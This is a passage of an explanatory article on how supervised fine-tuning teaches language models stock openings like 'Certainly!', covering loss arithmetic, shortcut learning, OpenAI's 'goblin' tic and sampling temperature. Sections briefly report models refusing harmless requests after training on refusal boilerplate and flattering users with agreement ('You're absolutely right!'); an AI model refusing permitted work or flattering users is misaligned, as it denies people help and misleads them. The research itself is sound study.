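# Stock opening phrases in demonstration data and what fine-tuned language models learn from them

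## What are stock openings, and when does learning them count as a mistake?

A stock opening is a phrase, such as "Certainly! Here is", that begins many of the answers in a dataset regardless of the request. Language models learn these phrases from demonstration data, which pairs requests with example answers for the model to imitate. Much of what a model learns this way is harmless, and some of it is merely tiresome to read. In some documented cases, however, a repeated phrase affects which requests a model refuses or how well it solves a problem.

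### From base model to assistant

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. A model trained further on demonstrations replies that the capital is Paris.

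That further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer wraps each request and answer in a chat template, a set of fixed markers and role labels that show where each message begins and ends, and trains the model to predict the example answer token by token. The loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the same as in the earlier training on general text. The RLHF Book explains that the data is different and that developers usually mask out the request, so only the answer counts toward the loss and the model doesn't learn to predict what users will ask.

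For a request x and an example answer with T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the objective is the average

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the next token of the example answer, given the request and the answer tokens before it. A good prediction costs little and a bad one costs a lot. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6.

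Developers train on many conversations at once and can average over them in more than one way. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an Nvidia model, describes a first stage that averages over all answer tokens in a batch, so that long answers weigh more than short ones, and a second stage that gives every conversation equal weight. The choice matters for boilerplate because, under equal weighting, each token in an eight-token refusal carries a hundred times the weight of a token in an 800-token essay.

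Both versions treat the words that solve the task the same way as the words around them. In the example answer "Certainly! The capital of France is Paris", "Certainly!" enters the average in the same way as "Paris". *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) splits the loss into a part for "capability" tokens, such as code and numbers, and a part for "style" tokens, such as "wait" or "but", and notes that earlier work had not explicitly distinguished the style part.

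### Five kinds of boilerplate

Boilerplate is any wording that would work just as well in another answer. Stock openings are the most visible kind, but the question of when learning them counts as a mistake also applies to other repeated text, including some in the requests.

- Agreeable openers welcome the request before answering it, as in "Of course!" or "Great question!" Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) in which Anthropic told its Claude model to avoid "Certainly!", "Absolutely!" and similar openers. The habit took other forms later. Breunig (2025), in *comparing system prompts across claude versions*, picked out a new line in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 that told the model never to begin by calling a question good, fascinating or profound.
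- Self-descriptions remind the user what is answering. "As an AI language model" is the familiar form. A sample reply in the RLHF Book to a user who asks how the model is doing begins "I'm just a computer program, so I don't have feelings".
- Refusal statements decline a request by formula. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, cite "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" as typical. They separate this statement from the rationale, the part of a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request. The statement would fit any refusal, whereas a warning about the penalties for counterfeiting fits only some.
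- Fixed answer layouts repeat a shape more than a wording. A common one restates the request, gives a numbered list with a heading for each item, and closes with a summary and an offer of more help, even when the user wanted a single fact.
- Fixed instruction wording belongs to the request. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 25*, reproduces a widely used template that starts every request with "Below is an instruction that describes a task." The wording can also be part of the task itself: Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, studied a puzzle game whose training instructions always gave the moves the same names, a frozen prompt that can leave a model using the old names after the instructions change.

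Much of the stock phrasing in model output seems to come from tuning. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared text from many models with a human reference corpus of English. The string "a testament to the" occurred 163 times per million words in the model text and never in the human corpus. It came mainly from instruction-tuned models and was rare or absent in base models. General web text is therefore unlikely to be the only source of the phrase, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT, because commercial models usually go through other kinds of training after it.

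### What a shortcut is

The classic case of a model learning the wrong thing from repeated wording comes from natural language inference, a simpler task than chat. A system reads two sentences and decides whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence about it that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true.

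Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only one of them should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI. The classifier scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

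The workers' habits left clues to the labels. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody" and "no" pointed to the contradiction label. So did "sleeping", because it contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For sentences that had to be true, workers made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". For sentences that might be true, they added an adjective or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think the guidelines encouraged some of this, because the worked example given to the workers changed two dogs in a field to "animals outdoors".

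The clues also inflated the scores of stronger models. When the researchers retrained three such inference models, the best was right on 93.4% of the test items that the one-sentence classifier got right and 72.7% of the others. The second figure is well above chance, so the model made some use of the premise, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it could do inference.

These habits skewed SNLI's overall distribution without making any individual sentence wrong, which makes the problem awkward to repair. If a curator deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue for the other two labels instead. Similarly, in demonstration data, an answer that opens with "Certainly!" may be excellent, and only a count over the whole dataset would reveal anything odd.

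Replacing the workers with language models has made this problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models essentially the same instructions the SNLI workers had received. A stronger classifier, again given only the hypotheses, scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. "Swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training pairs, usually to contradict the caption.

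*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut in general terms as a decision rule that does well on standard tests, where the data resemble the training data, but fails when conditions change. The paper's example is a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated shape, because it had learned to sort by position.

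Nothing in those training pictures indicated that the network should rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the "intended solution" depends on who is judging. For language models, a shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right output in training but is not what makes it right, so it fails on other data. Anyone who calls a stock opening a shortcut therefore has to say first what the output should depend on. A refusal should presumably depend on the harm in the request, and a mathematics answer on the problem.

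### Convention, taste or shortcut

Many learned phrases are harmless conventions. The chat template is an extreme example, since every conversation carries the same markers and developers want the model to follow them exactly. Visible phrases can also be useful conventions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, point out that a conventional phrase can orient a reader, and they do not treat a high count as proof of a fault. They reserve the term "verbal tic" for a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They would ask whether a repeated opening helps the reader or appears regardless of the task's length and content. The exact words are often arbitrary. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that commercial chat models differ noticeably in the first word of their answers.

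Other phrases are a matter of taste, since the answer would be just as correct without them, but readers find them grating. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which it says come off as disingenuous. Praise is harder to classify. "Great question!" may be just a mannerism, or it may accompany agreement that the user has not earned, and Wu and colleagues insist on separate evidence for the two. Counting phrases measures the mannerism, while detecting misleading flattery requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

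A phrase is part of a shortcut when learning it changes what the model does. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a convention when a model has correctly recognised a harmful request and needs a way to decline. But if training on the sentence leads the model to refuse harmless requests worded like harmful ones (false refusals), the model has learned a shortcut. A reader can't tell which has happened from only a few replies.

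### Testing for a shortcut

An experiment can show whether learning a stock opening was a mistake. The experimenter changes the phrase in the training data, holds everything else fixed, retrains the model, and checks whether its decisions or accuracy have changed. If only the wording of the answers is different, the phrase was a convention or a matter of taste. The change has to be made in the training data because a system prompt that bans "Certainly!" affects what the model writes but doesn't show what it had learned to associate with the word.

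Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually clean version of this experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, although they studied mid-training, the stage between the main training on general text and fine-tuning. In the mid-training data for the open model Olmo-3-7B, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are machine-written worked solutions. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample and trained again from the same starting point, with the same data order and random seed. They then supplied the first word of each answer on MATH-500, a set of math problems. The model trained on the original data got 2.4% of the problems right when its answers began with "Chicken", and on one factorization problem it made up a question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data got 37.2% right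 after "Chicken", close to the 38.3% the same model got after "Okay".

The model's performance in mathematics had thus come to depend on a word unrelated to mathematics. It is less clear whether this counts as a mistake, because the association helps whenever the word is present, and the weakness shows only when it is missing. "Okay" still had its effect after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data, possibly because the model had already learned the association in earlier training. Removing a phrase at one stage and finding no effect therefore does not show that the model would have been the same had it never seen the phrase. The result also may not hold for every model, since Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried.

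Kim and Kim applied the same logic to SFT. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary demonstrations and 256 safety demonstrations, adding, moving or removing the refusal statement while keeping the requests and rationales as constant as possible. Models trained on the statement refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Removing the statement also shortens the answer, which could itself affect the results, but the difference persisted when they controlled for length.

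By contrast, the refusal statement made little difference to average scores on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.08 with it and 53.25 without it, and Mistral-7B averaged 47.06 with it and 47.70 without it. Scores on individual tests changed more, by almost six points in one case, but the two models' scores changed in opposite directions on that test, which looks more like noise than harm from either format. An experimenter who checked only these scores would have concluded that the refusal statement was a harmless convention.

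## How do stock phrases get into the data, and how common are they?

Stock phrases reach demonstration data by at least four routes. The people who write the example answers may all follow the same style guide. Developers may use a fixed template to turn an older dataset into requests and answers. They may also copy answers from an existing chat model, or train a model on text that it or its predecessor generated. A single dataset can combine several of these routes, which often makes a particular phrase hard to trace.

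### Writers who follow one style guide

Some of the repetition is deliberate. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 demonstrations. They wanted the requests to vary as much as possible and the answers to share one style. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a uniform tone, and many of these acknowledge the question before answering it. In preliminary experiments, this consistent format generally improved performance. The researchers suspected that it helped the model reason in steps, as the prompt "let's think step-by-step" does.

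Researchers can also apply a style guide by selecting existing answers that fit it. Zhou and colleagues selected another 400 answers that suited a helpful assistant from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Their filter dropped answers written in the first person, answers that mentioned other answers, and answers shorter than 1,200 or longer than 4,096 characters. The selected answers resemble each other more than answers across the forums do, even though nobody wrote them to a common style.

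Developers have a reason to keep filtering for a uniform style. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of a smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The copy trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale of helpfulness. However, the filter also selected for quality, and the grader was ChatGPT, which may favour answers that sound like its own, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from uniformity.

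### Older datasets in a new wrapper

Before chat models became common, researchers built many datasets for single tasks such as translation, summarisation and inference. These contain no conversations. An item in SNLI, the inference dataset described earlier, is two sentences and a label. To turn it into a demonstration, a developer writes a template such as "Premise: … Hypothesis: … Does the premise imply the hypothesis?" and changes the labels to "Yes", "No" and "It is impossible to tell". A program then fills in the template for every item. Google's FLAN project popularised the method in 2021.

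If a developer writes ten templates for a dataset of 100,000 items and uses them equally, each template's wording appears 10,000 times. Most of this repeated text is fixed instruction wording in the request, but the answers repeat too, because each is a bare label or a short set phrase.

Conversion can also create a stock opening. Zhou and colleagues used 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, with the title as the request and the body as the answer. The articles typically began "This article...", which would be odd in a chat, so the researchers changed the beginning to "The following answer...". As much as a fifth of the dataset therefore had the same first words. They were more careful with Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of older tasks with written instructions. They took one random example from each of 50 tasks and edited some of them to match the style of their own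 answers. Using one example per task avoids repeating a task's template, but the editing reintroduces the researchers' own style.

### Answers copied from another chat model

Writing good answers by hand is slow, so in 2023 many developers began to take them from models that could already chat. Stanford researchers built Alpaca from 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. ShareGPT collected ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, and UltraChat consists of dialogues that ChatGPT generated. Developers who train on such data also train on the openings the source model uses most often.

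The "testament to" formula mentioned earlier appeared in tuned models from several developers, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* suggests copied training data as a plausible cause. This is only a guess, because developers who hire similar raters or use similar web text could arrive at the same phrase independently.

A better test needs a way to recognise a model by its wording. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* gave the same requests to five commercial chat models of late 2024, collected 11,000 responses from each, and trained a classifier to name the model that wrote a response. On responses it had not seen, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The study repeated the exercise with four open chat models and with their base versions, and removed different kinds of information from the text to find out what the classifier was using.

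| What the classifier received | Five commercial chat models | Four open chat models | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Given only the first token of each response, the classifier still identified about half of the responses correctly, for both the commercial and the open chat models. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly!" or "Below is", while Claude tended to refer back to the request with "According to the text" or "Based on the text". The base models' most frequent first words were much more alike, mainly "the", "and", "of", "to" and "in". This would fit with tuning giving models their characteristic openings, but part of the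 difference may come from the task, because the base models were continuing web text and the chat models were answering requests.

The classifier could also tell the chat models apart by layout. When the researchers replaced all the words with a placeholder and left only headings, lists, bold type and similar marks, it was still right about three times in four. Rewording a response should remove most of its stock phrases, but accuracy fell by only a few points on paraphrased responses, so the models must also differ in what they include.

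The researchers also tested whether these habits pass from one model to another through SFT. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on the same UltraChat dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5% and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on answers from Llama's chat version and the other on answers from Gemma's. A classifier told these copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. The training answers therefore strongly affected how these models wrote, but the classifier used whole responses, so the experiment does not isolate openings.

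It is harder to infer copied data from similar wording. In another test, the researchers trained the classifier without one model's responses, then used it to match those responses to the most similar of the remaining models. When Grok was left out, the classifier assigned 82.8% of its responses to ChatGPT. But the classifier had to choose one of the five other models, so ChatGPT may have been merely the closest match.

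Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, studied the problem in newer models working as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. The agents handled simulated customer service tasks, such as exchanging an item or cancelling a flight. A language model compared each agent's wording with that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scored the similarity from 1 to 5. Two other Anthropic configurations scored 3.87 and 3.85. The closest model from another company was the thinking version of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, at 3.65, while GPT-5 scored 2.70. Claude and Kimi-K2 both used "Excellent!" and "Perfect!" when reporting progress, although the system prompt had not asked for enthusiasm. Yang and colleagues interpret this as an inherited habit.

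In a controlled experiment, however, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 task records from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured its similarity both to Claude and to DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied no training data. The score for similarity in wording rose by 1.36 points for Claude and by 0.81 for DeepSeek-R1. Yang and colleagues think that training on good examples made the model more fluent in general, and therefore more similar to any fluent model. If so, well over half of the increase for Claude was not specific to Claude.

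A second measure, based on which optional tools the agents used and in what order, separated the two better. Similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while similarity to DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A shared "Perfect!" is therefore fairly weak evidence that one model learned from another. The scoring may have added to the problem, because the judge model's instructions were to find signs of copying and to look at opening and closing statements.

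### A model's own outputs and the goblins

Developers also train models on answers that the same model, or an earlier one in the series, generated. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) describes the best-documented case of a phrase spreading this way. It explains why the company's models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. A large percentage increase in a rare word can still affect very few answers, and the company was not especially alarmed at the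 time.

The habit became more conspicuous with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy's system prompt described a playful, wise mentor and told the model to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which implies about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been more evenly spread if the models had simply picked up a fashion from the internet.

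The system prompt accounted for some of this, and reinforcement learning accounted for more. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, called rollouts, and training makes the ones that earn high reward scores more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. It gave higher scores to the rollouts with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets, which OpenAI had not intended.

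The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not by itself explain the goblin mentions that appeared without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training, with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions, which suggests that a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt had carried over to other prompts.

SFT could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that begins with a reward for playful style. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, so the word becomes more frequent in later rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts as demonstrations, and a model trained on them produces the word more often still. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon"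 as part of the same tic, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

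The evidence is stronger for the reward than for the SFT data. The comparison of rollouts for the same task links the reward directly to the words. OpenAI reports that the demonstrations contained the words, but it does not report training a second version of GPT-5.5 on demonstrations without them. Some of the increase in GPT-5.5 could have come from other parts of its training, and the share due to SFT is unknown.

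"Goblin" is a verbal tic rather than a stock opening, since it usually appears inside a metaphor in the body of an answer. An opening would spread the same way, because no step in the loop depends on the word's position. If answers that began with "Great question!" earned slightly higher reward, they would become more common among the rollouts, and a developer who reused the rollouts for SFT would pass the phrase on. An opening might even spread more easily, because it fits almost any request, whereas "goblin" needs a suitable metaphor.

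### An opening with no published cause

Most familiar phrases have no such documented history. "You're absolutely right!" is probably the best-known opening associated with Anthropic's Claude, and The Register reported on users' irritation with it in August 2025. Anthropic does not appear to have published an explanation of it.

One possible source of the phrase is preference training, in which people or models compare answers and the training favours the ones they prefer. Wu and colleagues discuss work by Sharma and colleagues on older models, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, which found that answers matching a user's stated view often received higher ratings. Raters who like agreement may well like an opening that announces it. But that research did not trace this phrase, which could also have come from a style guide or copied answers. Outsiders can count how often Claude uses the phrase,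 but they can't search Anthropic's rewards and demonstrations as OpenAI searched its own.

### Patterns that were there before fine-tuning

Some repeated patterns come from sources other than fine-tuning data. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for repeated grammar instead of repeated words. They labelled each word with its part of speech and searched for sequences of labels that recurred, which they call syntactic templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

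Chat models use such templates heavily. When nine models summarised film reviews, an average of 95% of their outputs contained at least one six-word template, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. The gap was smaller for systematic reviews of medical evidence, which people also write to a formula. In that genre, 83.3% of the human texts contained a template, compared with an average of 88.3% of the models' outputs.

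To find out where the templates came from, Shaib and colleagues studied OLMo-7B Instruct, whose developers have released both its pre-training data (the general text used to train the base model) and its fine-tuning data. They listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six labels in a 10-billion-token sample of the pre-training data. About 75% of the templates in OLMo's output were on the list, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. The templates also tended to be nearer the top of the list, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences.

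OLMo also learned the templates early in pre-training. The researchers measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, at successive checkpoints. By the first checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, perplexity had fallen to about 200 for text that matched a template and about 500 for other text. Fine-tuning and preference training came much later, so they could not have been the original source of most of these patterns.

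Stock openings may have a different origin. A sequence of parts of speech is far more general than a phrase, and a sequence that is common in English is likely to appear in any sample of billions of words. The grammar of "Certainly! Here is" may be ordinary even if SFT is the reason so many answers start with it. The rarity of "a testament to the" in base models suggests that stock phrases can become common through fine-tuning. The two results are compatible if pre-training teaches a model many patterns and later training makes some of them much more frequent, but Shaib and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning changes how often a model uses each template.

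The two sources are also becoming harder to tell apart. Kobak and colleagues, whose work Wu and colleagues review, estimated that at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were processed with language models. Base models trained on recent text will therefore have been trained on some chat-model prose before they are fine-tuned on demonstrations.

### How common are stock phrases?

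No general figure exists for the share of demonstrations that begin with a stock phrase, and the leading companies keep their demonstration data private. In one of the few direct counts, 83% of Olmo-3-7B's synthetic reasoning traces opened with "Okay", but such traces are unusually uniform, and the share in ordinary chat demonstrations could be far lower. For most models, researchers have to count phrases in the output and infer what the training data contained.

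Frequency varies by phrase. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* counted "testament to" 222 times per million words of model text and 7 times per million in the human corpus. That is about once in 4,500 words for the models and once in 143,000 for people. If model answers average 500 words, about one in nine would contain the phrase. A reader would probably not notice this from a single answer, but someone who reads dozens a day would see the phrase several times a day.

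The 50% accuracy from one token shows that the five commercial models had different opening habits in late 2024, but not how common any opening was or which model repeated itself most. If all five had begun every answer with "Certainly!", the first token would have been useless for telling them apart.

Comparable figures for current models are scarce. Wu and colleagues surveyed eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few measurements of the newest releases. They also found user reports, some complaining of the same old phrases and others praising clearer prose. These reports cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many answers the users had read without noticing anything. Developers evidently still think the problem is worth working on. OpenAI published a note in September 2026 on stock terminology and awkward phrasing in its GPT-6 Sol and Luna models. In the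 same month, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro and replaced it three days later with a version meant to be less repetitive. The new version kept the same API name, so two researchers who counted phrases in "MiMo-V2.6-Pro" a few days apart could have measured different models.

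## Why does fine-tuning pick up a repeated opening so readily?

Suppose 60% of the answers in a dataset open with "Certainly", four other openers account for 10% each, and the opener doesn't depend on the request. A model fine-tuned on this dataset will learn roughly those proportions. It may then use "Certainly" in much more than 60% of its own answers, because common settings for generating text favour the most likely words.

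### Learning the proportions

For simplicity, treat each opener as one token. If opener i has a share qᵢ of the dataset and the model gives it a probability pᵢ, the average loss on the first token is

$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

The loss is lowest, at about 1.23, when every pᵢ equals qᵢ. A model that gave all five openers 20% would have a loss of 1.61. A model that gave "Certainly" 90% and the others 2.5% each would do only slightly better, at 1.54, because its loss would be high on the 40% of answers that open some other way. The SFT loss therefore penalises overuse of a common opener as well as underuse.

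In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested whether real models behave like this. They measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same request are identical. For the five openers, it is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.40. They proved that the model's collision probability differs from the data's by at most the square root of the excess loss, which is the loss above its lowest possible value. If the excess loss on the first token were 0.01, the model's collision probability for the openers would be between 0.30 and 0.50.

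Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models had collision probabilities typically 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. With enough training data, all four came close to the human level. On a similar measure for programming solutions, some models started out too repetitive and others too varied, and both moved towards the human level. With little data, a model could end up above or below the human level. The study did not cover openers, but they should be easier to learn than survey answers in one respect, because every demonstration contains one.

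Narrow data should produce narrow output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3. SFT on reasoning traces from only two source models removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. A version trained on answers from a broader mix of sources was 38% below the base model, but it started from the first version, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of broader data. Variety in wording held steady or increased, so these figures are better evidence about narrow data in general than about stock phrases.

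### Why the opener is quick to learn

The speed of learning depends on the gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the model. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the SFT loss as a comparison between the model's probabilities and a target that gives 1 to the token in the demonstration and 0 to every other token. The model computes a score zᵢ for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the average loss with respect to a token's score is then simply the predicted share minus the observed share:

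$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i$$

Suppose the base model gives "Certainly" a probability of 2%, and 60% of the demonstration answers open with it. Each of those answers contributes 0.02 − 1, or −0.98, to the gradient for the score of "Certainly", and every other answer contributes +0.02. The average is 0.02 − 0.60, or −0.58. Training moves against the gradient, so the score rises. In a typical batch of 32 answers, about 19 push the score up strongly and the other 13 push it down very weakly. As the model learns, the average gradient shrinks to −0.10 when the probability reaches 50%, and to zero at 60%.

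Fine-tuning can lower the average loss right away by making a repeated opening such as "Certainly" more likely at the start of every answer, whatever the request. This rarely works for content words. "Paris" correctly completes "The capital of France is" but not the same sentence about Italy. Making "Paris" more likely everywhere would help with one answer and harm many others, so the model has to connect the word to the request.

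This argument assumes that an update from one example carries over to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an approximate formula for that carry-over. For the first token of an answer, the formula multiplies the model's error on the training example by a measure of how similarly the model's scores for the training request and another request depend on its parameters, and by a factor that converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. If the similarity is high, the updates add up. It is probably high for openers, because the same chat-template markers come immediately before the first token of every answer.

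Repeated passes through the data increase the number of updates further. Zhou and colleagues trained on their 1,000 demonstrations for 15 passes and selected a version from between the fifth and tenth passes. As many as 200 of the answers began "The following answer...", so the selected model could have trained on those words 1,000 to 2,000 times, but only five to ten times on a fact that appeared in a single demonstration.

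### From 60% to 90%

A model's probabilities do not fully determine what users see. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely still. At temperature T, the model chooses opener i with probability

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The square is 0.36 for "Certainly" and 0.01 for each other opener. The squares add up to 0.40, so "Certainly" ends up with 90%.

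| Temperature | "Certainly" | Each other opener |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 0 (always the likeliest token) | 100% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The last row shows greedy decoding, which researchers often use because it makes results reproducible. Under greedy decoding, a model trained on a dataset in which "Certainly" opened 21% of responses and four other openers each began 19.75% would also produce "Certainly" every time. Counting greedy outputs can therefore greatly overstate how common an opener was in the training data.

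The effect compounds if developers train on the results. A model trained on answers sampled at temperature 0.5 would learn to give "Certainly" a probability of 90%, and sampling from that model at 0.5 would produce it 99.7% of the time. The word "goblin" spread through OpenAI's models in a similar loop, but there a reward favoured the word. In this example, "Certainly" only has to start out as the most common opening.

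Some later training can also sharpen the proportions. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning whose target is the base model's distribution raised to a power. A model trained this way would favour common responses even at a temperature of 1. The power applies to whole responses, so the shares of individual openers would not match the table exactly.

Preference training can have a similar side effect when it lowers the probability of rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. The probability that an update removes from one token goes mainly to tokens that were already likely. In the five-opener example, suppose an update pushes down "Great", one of the 10% openers. In the simplest calculation, the score of every other opener rises in proportion to its current probability, so the score of "Certainly"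 rises six times as much as each of the remaining three. With a step size of 1, "Certainly" goes from 60% to about 75%, while the other three fall from 10% to about 7.5% each, even though only "Great" was rejected.

### How part of a request becomes a cue

So far, the opener has not depended on the request. Now suppose half of the requests start with "Can you", and 90% of the answers to those open with "Certainly", compared with 30% of the answers to the other half, so the overall share is still 60%.

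If the model predicts 60% for every request, the average gradient is zero over the whole dataset, but −0.30 over the "Can you" half and +0.30 over the other half. Training therefore pushes any parameter that responds to "Can you" in a consistent direction. By learning the difference, the model can lower its average loss on the first token from 1.23 to 1.02, assuming the remaining openers are equally common within each half.

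The same calculation would apply to any other feature that tends to accompany an opener, so training can teach a shortcut in the same way as a good rule. If dangerous-sounding words in requests tend to accompany apologies, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests that contain those words.

Models learn to associate behaviour with the style of a request. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on requests in particular styles, such as those beginning "Write a news story to". The models improved on test requests in the same style but generally got worse at following instructions in other styles. They also became more vulnerable to malicious requests that matched the training style. These changes matter more than a stock opener, although the results do not show which words in the answers changed.

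### Which tokens fine-tuning moves

By this arithmetic, fine-tuning should strongly affect stock wording, especially at the start of an answer. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in three pairs of models, each made up of a base model and an aligned version tuned to act as an assistant. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct were aligned with only SFT, and Llama-2-7B-Chat with both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

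For each of 1,000 requests, the aligned model wrote an answer by greedy decoding. At every position, the researchers then gave the base model the same request and the same answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. They sorted the positions into three groups:

- At an unshifted position, the chosen token was also the base model's first choice. For Llama-2, this was true of 77.7% of positions.
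- At a marginal position, it was the base model's second or third choice. This accounted for another 14.5%.
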